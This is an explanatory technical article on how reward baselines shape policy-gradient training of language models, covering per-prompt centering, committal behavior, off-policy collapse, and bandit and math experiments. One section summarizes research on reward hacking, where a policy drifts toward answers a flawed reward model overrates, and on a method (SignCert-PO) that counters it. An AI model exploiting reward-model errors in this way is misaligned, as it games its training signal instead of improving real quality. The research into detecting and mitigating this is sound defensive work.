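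With the global mean as the baseline, training raises the probability of both answers to the first prompt, including the worse one, and lowers the probability of both answers to the second, including the better one. With per-prompt means, it raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one on both prompts.

If these are the only possible answers, each with probability 0.5 and its own logit, the average update is the same for both means, as it is for any baseline that does not depend on the answer drawn. On the first prompt, the global mean gives the answers upward pushes of 3 and 4, but raising one answer's probability lowers the other's, so only the difference of 1 remains in the average update.

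A single draw gives very different results. The next table shows the probability of the better answer to the first prompt after one update with a step size of 0.1, starting from 0.5.

| Answer drawn | Global mean | Prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worse (reward 5) | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Better (reward 6) | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With the prompt's own mean as the baseline, either draw moves the policy toward the better answer. With the global mean, the update on the first prompt makes whichever answer the policy drew more likely, and the small real preference between the answers emerges only after many draws. On the second prompt, the update makes the drawn answer less likely, even when it is the better one.

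A training step can sample only a small fraction of the possible answers to a real prompt. If the prompt's rewards are generally high, using a global mean as the baseline shifts probability toward the sampled answers and away from all the others, some of which may be better. If its rewards are generally low, the unsampled answers gain probability, whether they are good or bad. These effects cancel only over many samples.

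The batch mean has the same weakness and also depends on which prompts happen to share the batch. If the first prompt appears alongside one whose answers score 9 and 10, the batch mean is 7.5, and training lowers the probability of the same two answers that it raised when the baseline was the global mean of 2.

If a share s of the score variance lies between prompts, the average squared advantage is 1/(1 − s) times as large with a global mean as with exact per-prompt means. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's shares of 34 and 64 percent give rough estimates of about 1.5 and 2.8 for this factor. Their shares come from a fixed dataset of answers, and the factor would probably be larger for a single policy whose answers to a prompt resemble each other.

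Per-prompt centering removes the prompt-specific offset C(x), whatever its size, but it requires several answers per prompt or a good prediction of the mean. The penalty during reward-model training is a partial substitute. It should bring the prompts' reward levels closer together, which would make subtracting a global or batch mean less harmful.

### How can a small error reverse a push?

After per-prompt centering, many advantages are close to zero, so a small error in the reward can change their sign. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 5 and 6, but the reward model overrates the worse one by 1.2 and gives it 6.2. The mean becomes 6.1, so the worse answer has an advantage of +0.1 and the better one −0.1. Training then pushes the worse answer's probability up and the better one's down. An error that affected both answers equally would have canceled when the mean was subtracted.

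With the global mean of 2 as the baseline, the same error would not change either sign, because both answers would still score far above 2. But a baseline this far from the rewards keeps the signs stable only by giving both answers the same sign, regardless of which is better.

An error in one answer's reward can also reverse the effect of training on another answer. For example, four answers with true rewards of 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean of 5.5. If the reward model gives the worst answer 8 instead of 4, the mean rises to 6.5. The answer with a reward of 6 is then below the mean, so training lowers its probability instead of raising it, even though its own reward is correct.

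Such errors are common, and in a group of two answers, every wrong ranking gives both advantages the wrong sign. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on human comparisons of summaries, and on new pairs the models' rankings matched the annotators' only 66 to 71 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects inconsistent annotators, but even reward models that differed only in the random seeds of their pretraining and fine-tuning gave their highest scores to different answers, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time.

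### Can training discount unreliable signs?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that advantages with the wrong sign often cause reward hacking. When a bad answer receives a positive advantage, training makes it more probable. The policy then drifts toward answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, which produces more wrong signs. The learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

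Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and computes the reward as w · h plus a constant, where w is a list of learned weights. If h̄ is the average of the features over the group, the advantage of answer j is w · (hⱼ − h̄), and the constant cancels. Changing the weights by an amount of length ε changes this advantage by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

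Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where Aⱼ is the advantage. A sign is fragile if the answer's reward is close to the group mean or its features are unusual for the group.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the group's average, which gives Δ values of 0.5 and 0.25. With ε = 0.3, the multipliers are 0.4 and −0.2, so the first answer's advantage shrinks to 0.2 and the second's becomes −0.1. The method reverses the sign of the most fragile advantages, those with Δ below ε. It resets ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction of answers, between 10 and 50 percent in the experiments, gets a negative multiplier. Because the multiplier depends on the answer drawn, it changes the average update, unlike a valid baseline.

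Ono and colleagues measured true quality with a stronger "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller reward model on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then used the gold model to judge the finished policies. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The policies were Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained with eight answers per group. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. Dr.GRPO is a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The fourth column gives the best result from three other methods for countering reward hacking.

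| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

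SignCert-PO is clearly ahead in two of the six settings and clearly behind in one. Its other leads are at most 3 points, which is within or close to the variation between runs. Dr.GRPO left both models worse on instructions than they were before training.

The large gap for Pythia 1B arises mostly because SignCert-PO avoids Dr.GRPO's late decline. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8 percent during training before falling to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its high point would have closed most of the gap, but in practice there is no gold model to identify that point.

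Several measurements support the proposed mechanism. When an answer had a larger Δ, its advantage more often had the same sign under the gold model. As training went on, wrong signs became more frequent with Dr.GRPO and stayed much rarer with SignCert-PO. A simpler variant that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3 percent on Pythia 1B, so most of the benefit came from giving less weight to answers near the group mean. Unusual features mattered less in that experiment than in the toy example, where the reward model strongly overrated two answers with odd features and ordinary training converged on them.

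SignCert-PO is sensitive to its settings. On Pythia 1B, reversing 10 percent of the pushes gave no benefit, while reversing 40 percent worked best. The team chose this fraction and the settings of the competing methods using the gold model's scores on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do. With a very weak KL penalty, SignCert-PO collapsed too.

More preference data did not always help. When Ono and colleagues trained the reward model on ten times as many pairs, SignCert-PO scored up to 77.9 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for Dr.GRPO. With twenty times as many, the reward model overfitted, and SignCert-PO scored at most 56.1 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for Dr.GRPO. These results come from single runs.

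Keeping the reward model accurate is an alternative to discounting its errors. Retraining it on the policy's new answers during training raised Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B from 21.0 to 57.6 percent, close to SignCert-PO's 60.0. Combining the two methods gave 62.3. A judge from another model family, Gemma 3, ranked the methods in the same order but preferred SignCert-PO's summaries to the references only 43.7 percent of the time. No human judged the results, and the answers were at most 63 tokens long.

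## Can two equally noisy baselines produce different models?

Two baselines equally far above and below the least noisy baseline are equally noisy, but they can produce policies of different quality. In *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), some training runs with the lower baseline settled on a poor option, while every run with the higher baseline found the best one.

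Most of the evidence in this section comes from bandits, small simulated tasks in which a policy picks one of a few options and immediately receives a reward. A prompt with a handful of possible answers is one example. These experiments don't involve language models or human preferences. One other analysis covers verifiable rewards.

### One draw under two baselines

In the three-answer example, the optimal baseline is about 0.495. Baselines of 0 and 0.99 are equally far from it, and both give a variance of 0.199. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C after one update with a step size of 1, starting from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

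| Answer drawn | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward 1) | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| B (reward 0.5) | 0.39, 0.43, 0.18 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.21 |
| C (reward 0) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.07 |

Averaged over the three possible draws, the probability of A rises to 0.56 with the low baseline and 0.55 with the high one. But the individual outcomes differ greatly, especially when the policy draws the mediocre answer B.

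This matters because the next answer comes from the updated policy. The chance of drawing B three times in a row is 7 percent if the baseline stays at 0 and 0.7 percent if it stays at 0.99, compared with 2.7 percent if the policy never changed. With the baseline at 0, those three draws raise B's probability to 0.63.

A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training reinforces whatever the policy happened to sample, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so training moves probability away from recent samples and toward other answers. This non-committal behavior can slow learning, but it makes the policy less likely to get stuck.

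### What happened in the experiments?

The optimal baseline changes with the policy. To keep the variances equal throughout training, Chung and colleagues recomputed this baseline at every step and then added or subtracted 0.5.

They trained with natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities. If each answer has its own logit, drawing answer y changes only that answer's logit, by

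α (r − b) / π(y).

The ordinary update changes the sampled answer's logit by α(r − b)(1 − π(y)). For an answer with a probability of 0.95 and an advantage of 0.5, the ordinary update is only 0.025α, while the natural update is 0.53α. Unlike the natural update, the ordinary one shrinks toward zero as the policy becomes certain of the answer.

The main experiment had three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the best option with a probability of under 1 percent, the second with 12 percent and the worst with 88 percent. With the low baseline, runs quickly became almost deterministic, and several ended on the option worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended there. All 15 runs with the high baseline and all 15 with the mean reward as the baseline reached the best option, but the mean-reward runs were slow.

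The starting point made a large difference. When all three options began equally likely, the minimum-variance baseline and the mean reward both worked very well, and only the low baseline still led some runs to the wrong option. The choice of baseline also mattered less when learning rates were small.

With ordinary policy gradient, some runs using the low baseline again had not reached the best option when training stopped. These runs may only have been slow. Chung and colleagues proved that, with two options, ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better one whatever the baseline, as long as the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

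Results were less uniform on tasks with many steps. One task was a grid of four rooms, with the best goal in the farthest room and two lesser goals closer to the start. Under natural policy gradient, low baselines reduced entropy faster, and the lowest produced a policy that reached no goal. Higher baselines led to more reward, but the policies did not fully converge on the best route. Under ordinary policy gradient, the same baseline changes made little difference. When the team scaled the changes to the size of the advantages, higher baselines again preserved more entropy but led to less reward.

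### When does the least noisy baseline fail?

Chung and colleagues proved the main experiment's result mathematically. On the task with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of choosing a poor option forever. Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best option with probability 1, despite its higher variance. The theorem assumes noise-free rewards, a separate logit for each option, a constant step size and one sample per update from the current policy.

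The failure occurs because each draw of the middle option increases its advantage on the next draw. If all three options start equally likely, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.57. The middle option's reward of 0.7 is above that, so drawing it makes it more probable. As its probability grows, its weight in the baseline formula shrinks, because a very likely answer has a small squared score. The baseline therefore falls toward 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the middle option's advantage grows from 0.13 toward 0.2.

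A baseline of 0.85 prevents this. The best option then has an advantage of +0.15, the middle one −0.15 and the worst −0.85. The best option gains probability whichever option the policy draws. But choosing such a baseline requires roughly knowing the best and second-best rewards.

The mean reward also starts at 0.57, but it rises toward 0.7 as the model chooses the middle option more often. That option's advantage therefore shrinks toward zero.

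A baseline can be too high. Mei, Dai and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) that if the baseline exceeds the best reward, natural policy gradient lowers the probability of every answer it samples, so the policy never settles on one answer.

### How fast can a policy safely commit?

Mei and colleagues made the idea of commitment precise. Suppose the policy draws the same answer a at every step, and let πₜ(a) be that answer's probability after t updates. The committal rate of a training algorithm on answer a is the largest power κ for which 1 − πₜ(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ. Formally,

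κ = sup{κ′ ≥ 0 : limsup t^κ′ (1 − πₜ(a)) < ∞}, as t goes to infinity.

A rate of 0 means the probability does not approach 1 at any polynomial speed, and an infinite rate means it approaches 1 faster than any power of t, for example exponentially.

The critical value is 1. The chance of drawing the same poor answer at every step is the product of its probabilities at each step. If the chance of drawing something else is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, so the policy is certain to try another answer eventually. If the chance of drawing something else is instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never drops below 1/2, and the policy may never try another answer.

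Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find the best answer with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every poor answer. This condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates meets it with a rate of 0. The table gives the results for positive, noise-free rewards.

| Update | Committal rate on a poor answer | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, no baseline | infinite | can settle on a poor answer |
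| Natural gradient, mean reward | 1 | finds the best answer |
| Natural gradient, baseline between the two best rewards | 0 | finds the best answer |
| Natural gradient, baseline above the best reward | 0 | wanders |
| Ordinary gradient, no baseline | 1 | finds the best answer |

The result for the mean reward comes from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a joint paper by members of both teams. It explains the benefit of a value baseline (the policy's expected reward) without appealing to variance. In natural policy gradient, the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without this baseline, because the update divides by the probabilities of increasingly rare answers.

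The baseline changes how fast the policy commits to an answer. When one answer dominates, the expected reward is almost equal to that answer's reward, so its advantage is close to zero. Repeated draws of that answer then raise its logit in proportion to log t, rather than t as they would without a baseline. The committal rate drops from infinity to 1, and the policy keeps trying other answers. Once it draws better ones often enough, the expected reward rises above the dominant answer's reward, and that answer begins to lose probability.

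With this baseline, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. The proof uses the exact expected reward, which can only be estimated in real training. If rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a learning rate that depends on the true rewards and shrinks over time. The policy can still be extremely slow to leave a suboptimal option. In a simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, it started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best option and took about 8 million steps to leave it.

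### Why doesn't this contradict the unbiasedness proof?

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged covers only a single step from a given policy. Training takes many steps, and each random step determines which policy generates the next answer. Two baselines can therefore produce the same average step from every policy and still lead individual runs to different final policies.

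For natural policy gradient with two answers, the average update can be calculated exactly. The rewards are 1 and 0, and p is the probability of the better answer. Let θ be the better answer's logit minus the other's, α the step size and b the baseline. Drawing the better answer changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse one changes it by αb/(1 − p). The average change per step is therefore α(1 − b) + αb = α, whatever p and b are.

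If b = −1 and a few unlucky draws have pushed p down to 0.01, one draw in a hundred raises θ by 200α, and each of the other 99 lowers it by about 1.01α. The average step is still +α, but almost every step lowers θ and makes the draw that would raise it rarer. In some runs that draw never comes. Chung and colleagues ran this task 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs ended on the worse answer, from the smallest step size to the largest.

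A single run can therefore fail even if the average across runs improves forever. Huge jumps in a few successful runs raise the average logit, but they don't help a developer who trains a model once.

### Does ordinary policy gradient avoid the problem?

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with unlimited training, ordinary policy gradient without a baseline finds the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two options have the same average reward.

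Real training stops much earlier. In the paper's simulations with four options, all runs at learning rates of 1 and 10 converged within a million steps. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best option at a rate of 100, as were three in ten at a rate of 1,000. The only previous guarantee for a constant rate, from *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), would have required a rate below about 0.00007 on this task.

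Guarantees for a limited number of steps are still very strict. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total reward lost during n steps, provided the learning rate is at most

Δmin² / (120 Δmax log(nk)),

where k is the number of options, and Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps between the best reward and a lower one. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and 1,000 steps, the limit is about 0.00026. The constant may be loose, but the squared gap probably is not. In a continuous-time version of the problem, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore found cases where a learning rate equal to a large enough multiple of Δmin² makes the loss grow in proportion to n. Training can thus need very small steps when the second-best answer is almost as good as the best.

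### How large a step is safe with verifiable rewards?

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* takes up the same problem for language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The alignment Δμ measures how far an update direction points along the gradient gap, the difference between the average scores of successes and failures. The analysis follows the log-odds of the solve rate p, log(p/(1 − p)), and shows that a step of size η changes them by

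ηΔμ, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)η².

Here G bounds the length of an answer's score, and L bounds how quickly the score changes as the parameters move. The gain grows with η but the possible error grows with η², so a large enough step in the right direction can still do harm. A step of at most Δμ/(2(L + 8G²)) keeps the error to at most half the gain. For example, if Δμ is 0.1 and L + 8G² is 10, a step of 0.005 gains 0.0005 with an error of at most 0.00025. A step of 0.02 gains 0.002, but the error can reach 0.004.

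The paper constructs a problem in which every update has positive alignment, but a constant step that is too large still lowers the solve rate at every update until it reaches zero. The limit on step size is therefore not just an artifact of a cautious bound.

With only a few samples, the baseline affects how closely the update's direction aligns with the gap between the average scores of successes and failures. Since the score averages to zero, the average score of successes is (1 − p) times the gap and that of failures is −p times the gap, where p is the probability of success. Making successes more likely and making failures less likely therefore both move the model in the direction of the gap on average. A negative baseline would make failures more likely too, which pushes the update in the opposite direction.

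With pass-or-fail rewards, a safe baseline is easy to find because any number strictly between 0 and 1 separates the good answers from the bad. In a model with a separate logit for each answer, natural policy gradient with such a baseline raises the solve rate at every step. This guarantee doesn't hold for graded rewards from a reward model, because a mediocre answer, like B in the example, can score above the baseline.

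The largest safe step also depends on answer length and solve rate. If the analysis treats each answer as a sequence of tokens, the limit is roughly proportional to Δμ(1 − p)/T, where p is the solve rate and T is the typical length. Standard GRPO divides by length and takes steps proportional to Δμ√(p(1 − p))/T. At a solve rate of 0.5, the factors 1 − p and √(p(1 − p)) are both 0.5. At 0.99, GRPO's factor is about 0.1 but the limit's is 0.01, so GRPO's steps become too large relative to the limit. The paper suggests this may be why training sometimes stalls below perfect accuracy.

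In three GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, accuracy rose with accumulated alignment along roughly the curve the theory predicts, which supports the link between alignment and progress. But all three runs used the same algorithm, so they don't show how different baselines would have performed.

### How much carries over to language models?

In language models too, an update with a low baseline reinforces mediocre samples as well as good ones, and the next samples come from the updated model. Averaging over a group of answers makes a misleading update less likely but does not remove this feedback loop. Mei and colleagues' results also hold for any fixed number of samples per step.

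The theorems carry over much less well to language models. They assume a separate logit for each answer, whereas a language model's answers share parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for arbitrary learning rates to policies built from linear features, but only under conditions on those features, and a language model is far from linear. The number of possible answers is another obstacle. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a learning-rate threshold inversely proportional to the number of options, which would be practically zero for a model that can write billions of answers.

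A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so it is probably more likely to commit to an opening, a style or a solution method than to one exact text. Small learning rates and a KL penalty should weaken this tendency to commit, while a strongly skewed starting policy, which is normal after pretraining, should strengthen it. Mei and colleagues argue that popular methods such as PPO resemble natural policy gradient, and that this explains why the results of these methods vary so much between random seeds. The resemblance is loose, and they did not test the explanation on language models.

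Diversity can also fall for reasons other than the baseline. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that, in a toy problem with two equally correct answers, REINFORCE scales each answer's update by its current probability. The more likely answer therefore gains more even in the average update, which is the same for every baseline.

The trap that Chung and colleagues describe depends on the policy being trained on its own samples. They proved that natural policy gradient finds the best option under any bounded baseline if a separate behavior policy keeps sampling every option often enough and importance ratios correct for the difference between the two policies. The behavior policy's probability of sampling its least likely option can fall over time, but it must fall more slowly than 1/√t.

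## What does the baseline decide when another policy wrote the answers?

The baseline drops out of the average update when a model trains on its own answers, but when another policy wrote the answers, it stays in and helps determine which policy the training moves toward. In that case, even a slightly too high baseline can ruin the model.

The collapses in this section come from training on mathematics problems with automatic checks. One study, on suppressing undesirable answers, uses learned reward models.

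### Why does the unbiasedness proof fail?

Off-policy training is hard to avoid. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewards for code, web tasks or human feedback can take minutes or hours to arrive, and that strict on-policy training must discard each answer after a single update. Usually, an older copy of the model writes the answers and is updated from time to time.

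Write μ for the behavior policy and π for the policy in training. The average update is

E_μ[(r − b)s] = E_μ[rs] − bE_μ[s],

where s is still the score under π. The score averages to zero over π's answers but generally not over μ's, so the last term remains. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) accordingly describes a gradient computed from another policy's samples as a biased estimate.

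If each answer has its own logit, the average score E_μ[s] is μ − π. Suppose μ produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, and π has moved to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average score is then (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which points from π back toward μ. Supervised fine-tuning on μ's answers, which trains a model to imitate them whatever their rewards, follows the same direction. A baseline of 1 subtracts this vector from the update and pushes π further from μ, while a baseline of −1 adds it and pulls π back.

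Immediately after a refresh, the two policies are identical, so the baseline has no effect on the average update. Its influence grows as π moves away from the policy that wrote the answers.

Importance ratios remove the problem in principle, because they turn an average over μ's answers into an average over π's. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more probable under π, the product is about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate the update. Many systems therefore cap the ratios or leave them out, which makes the baseline matter again.

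### The objective behind the update

Without importance ratios, the average update is the gradient of E_μ[(r − b) log π(y)], not of the model's expected reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) splits the training loss, which is the negative of this expectation, into four parts.

1. Separate the answers with rewards of zero or more from those with negative rewards. Up to a constant, the loss is −Σ μ(y) r(y) log π(y) over the first group, plus Σ μ(y) |r(y)| log π(y) over the second, plus b Σ μ(y) log π(y) over all answers.
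2. Let R⁺ be the sum of μ(y) r(y) over the answers with nonnegative rewards. Dividing each term by R⁺ gives a probability distribution, μ⁺, which favors answers that are both common under μ and highly rewarded. Define R⁻ and μ⁻ in the same way from the sizes of the negative rewards.
3. For any fixed distribution q, −Σ q(y) log π(y) equals KL(q ‖ π) plus a constant. Applying this to all three sums gives

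loss = constant + R⁺ KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − b KL(μ ‖ π).

Training lowers the loss, so it moves π toward μ⁺ and away from μ⁻. The last term pulls the model toward the behavior policy when the baseline b is negative and pushes it away when b is positive.

In the three-answer example the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so with a baseline of 0, R⁻ is zero and R⁺ is the mean reward, 0.65. The distribution μ⁺ is (0.5, 0.15, 0)/0.65, or about (0.77, 0.23, 0). The target of off-policy training is therefore a policy that still gives the mediocre answer B almost a quarter of the time, whereas the target of on-policy training with the same baseline would be a policy that gives only A.

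Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, describe REINFORCE with infrequent refreshes similarly. Between refreshes, training reduces the KL divergence to a fixed, reward-weighted version of the answer distribution. The model approaches the best answers through a series of intermediate targets, each built from the last.

### Why does the push on bad answers have no limit?

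Raising the probability of a good answer can lower the loss only so far, because log π(y) cannot exceed zero, but lowering the probability of a bad answer can reduce the loss without limit, because log π(y) has no lower bound. For example, if μ writes an answer 20 percent of the time and its advantage is −1, each tenfold cut in its probability under π, such as from 0.1 to 0.01, lowers the loss by 0.46, however small the probability already is.

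On-policy training avoids this because a model seldom samples an answer that it has made improbable. When the answer's probability is 0.001, the average push on its logit is also about 0.001. Off-policy, μ keeps supplying the answer at its old rate, so the average push stays at about 0.2, which is 200 times as strong. This continuing push can damage other answers because a language model produces them all with the same weights. If each answer had its own logit, the push would do little harm, since the answer is already improbable.

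Le Roux and colleagues observed such damage when they trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training questions from the starting model, then made one training pass through this fixed collection. Correct solutions earned +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline, KL penalty or importance ratios. Test accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs were degenerate and lacked even the phrase that introduces the final answer.

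Lowering the baseline to the smallest reward removes every negative advantage and bounds the loss. With rewards of +1 and −1, the baseline becomes −1 and wrong answers contribute nothing, but the model then learns only from correct answers. Le Roux and colleagues instead propose a tapered method, which gradually removes the influence of wrong answers as the model stops producing them.

### Where does training end up?

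The loss can fall forever even as the policy converges. Arnal and colleagues proved what the policy converges to when each answer has its own logit, each update uses the exact average gradient, and the step size is small enough. The algorithm, which they call Asymmetric REINFORCE, is plain REINFORCE on the behavior policy's answers, with an adjustable baseline and no importance ratios.

Let r̄ be the behavior policy's mean reward. In each step, the logit of answer y changes in proportion to

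μ(y)(r(y) − b) − (r̄ − b)π(y).

The first term is a constant. The second term depends on the answer's current probability and has a sign set by whether the baseline is above or below r̄.

**Below the mean reward**, the second term acts as a brake: the more probable an answer becomes, the more the term holds it back. Training then converges to a single limit, whatever the starting policy:

π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ) / (r̄ − b).

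The constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. The limit policy's mean reward is at least as high as the behavior policy's. Raising the baseline toward r̄ can remove answers from the limit policy but never adds any.

**When the baseline equals the mean reward**, nothing slows a logit as its answer gains probability. Every logit changes at a constant rate, and the answer with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − r̄) takes all the probability unless other answers tie with it exactly.

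When the baseline b is above the mean reward r̄, the second term gives a larger boost to answers that are already more probable, so the result depends on the starting policy. Training can end on answer y if μ(y)(r(y) − b) − μ(z)(r(z) − b) + b − r̄ is positive for every other answer z.

The table applies these rules to A, B and C, with μ fixed at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a mean reward of 0.65.

| Baseline | Limit policy (A, B, C) | Mean reward of the limit |
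|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.61, 0.27, 0.12) | 0.74 |
| 0 | (0.77, 0.23, 0) | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | (0.84, 0.16, 0) | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.65 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | all A, all B or all C, depending on the start | 1, 0.5 or 0 |

With a baseline of 0.2, the values of μ(y)(r(y) − b) are 0.40, 0.09 and −0.04, and r̄ − b is 0.45. Subtracting τ = 0.02 from the two positive values leaves 0.38 and 0.07, and dividing these by 0.45 gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. Answer B's probability falls to zero once the baseline reaches 0.375.

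In the last row, C wins even though a baseline of 1 never pushes C up when μ writes it. Suppose that training starts from a policy that gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.05 and C 0.85. The behavior policy writes C only a fifth of the time, so direct pushes against C are rare. It writes B more often, and each push against B moves most of the freed probability to C, the model's most likely answer. Overall, C's logit rises by 0.0975 per unit of step size and A's by only 0.035. In on-policy training, the model would write C 85 percent of the time, and the direct pushes would bring C down.

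### Why not set the baseline just below the mean?

In the table, higher baselines look better up to 0.65, because A is both the best answer and the most common one. The pattern is different when the best answer is rare.

Suppose that μ produces A with probability 0.05, B with 0.60 and C with 0.35, and that B's reward is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The mean reward is 0.53. With the baseline at that value, A's weight is 0.05 × 0.47, or about 0.02, and B's is 0.60 × 0.27, or about 0.16. The trained policy ends up with all its probability on B and none on A, the best answer. This can also happen with a baseline below the mean. In this example, A keeps some probability only if the baseline is under about 0.22.

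Which answers survive a round matters because training usually takes several rounds. The policy from each round writes the answers for the next, so an answer that vanishes in one round cannot return in the next. Arnal and colleagues proved that with a baseline below the original mean reward, no round lowers the mean reward, and the policy concentrates exponentially fast on answers that share one reward level. That level is the highest possible only if the baseline is below a threshold that depends on the original behavior policy.

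Very low baselines are safe but slow. In the example, a baseline of 0 leaves A at 0.09 after the first round and B at 0.91. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1/0.8, so A overtakes B in round 12. With a baseline of −1, the factor is only 2/1.8, so A takes 24 rounds to overtake B.

These limits assume that each round runs to convergence. Real rounds have fewer steps, so an answer loses less of its probability before the next refresh. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be lower when refreshes are less frequent.

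This advice is the reverse of what on-policy experiments suggested. In those experiments, Chung and colleagues found that low baselines made small policies commit too early, because whatever a policy happened to sample became more likely to be sampled again. When the answers come from a fixed distribution, a low baseline pulls the model back toward the variety in that distribution, while a high baseline makes the policy deterministic.

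### A test with 100 options

Arnal and colleagues first checked the theory on a simulated task with 100 options, whose rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The behavior policy chose its most likely option about one time in ten and its least likely about five times in a million. Its mean reward was about 0.5405, and the best option had a reward of 0.999.

After one long round, policies trained with baselines just below that mean still used many options, while those with baselines at or above it used only one. No baseline brought the trained policy's mean reward above about 0.89, because training either had not yet moved enough probability to the rare, excellent options or had already eliminated them. With a baseline just above that mean, the one remaining option was also worse than the best option that remained with a baseline just below it.

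They then ran 40 rounds of 500 steps each. Policies with a baseline at or above the behavior policy's mean reward stopped improving after the first round. Policies with lower baselines improved from round to round, but those with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, only slightly below the exact mean, ended at a lower reward than those with baselines of 0.5 or less. As in the rare-answer example, a baseline below the mean is not always enough to keep the best option.

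### What happened in language models?

A single baseline for all prompts is below the mean reward on easy prompts and above it on hard ones. This mismatch only adds noise in on-policy training, but in off-policy training it can put hard prompts in the unstable range.

This may help explain the collapse on GSM8K. About a third of the training answers were wrong, so the mean reward was roughly +0.33, well above the baseline of 0. But on any question the starting model got wrong more than half the time, the mean reward was negative, so the baseline was above it.

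Arnal and colleagues therefore set the baseline relative to each prompt's group mean and varied the offset from −0.5 to +0.3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school-level problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The behavior policy generated eight answers per prompt, and they refreshed this policy every 250 training steps. They used no importance ratios and no KL penalty.

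Among negative offsets, those closer to zero tended to give higher training accuracy. Test accuracy followed the same pattern more weakly. At offsets of zero and above, both collapsed, and larger offsets made this happen sooner. Entropy also fell faster with higher baselines. The smaller Qwen model behaved the same way.

With an offset of zero, Llama collapsed only near the end of the run, so chance might have played a part. The team repeated this setting seven times and also ran an offset of −0.1 seven times. Every run at zero collapsed, while the runs at −0.1 stayed stable. With rewards of 1 and 0, the equivalent of the −0.1 offset would be only −0.05.

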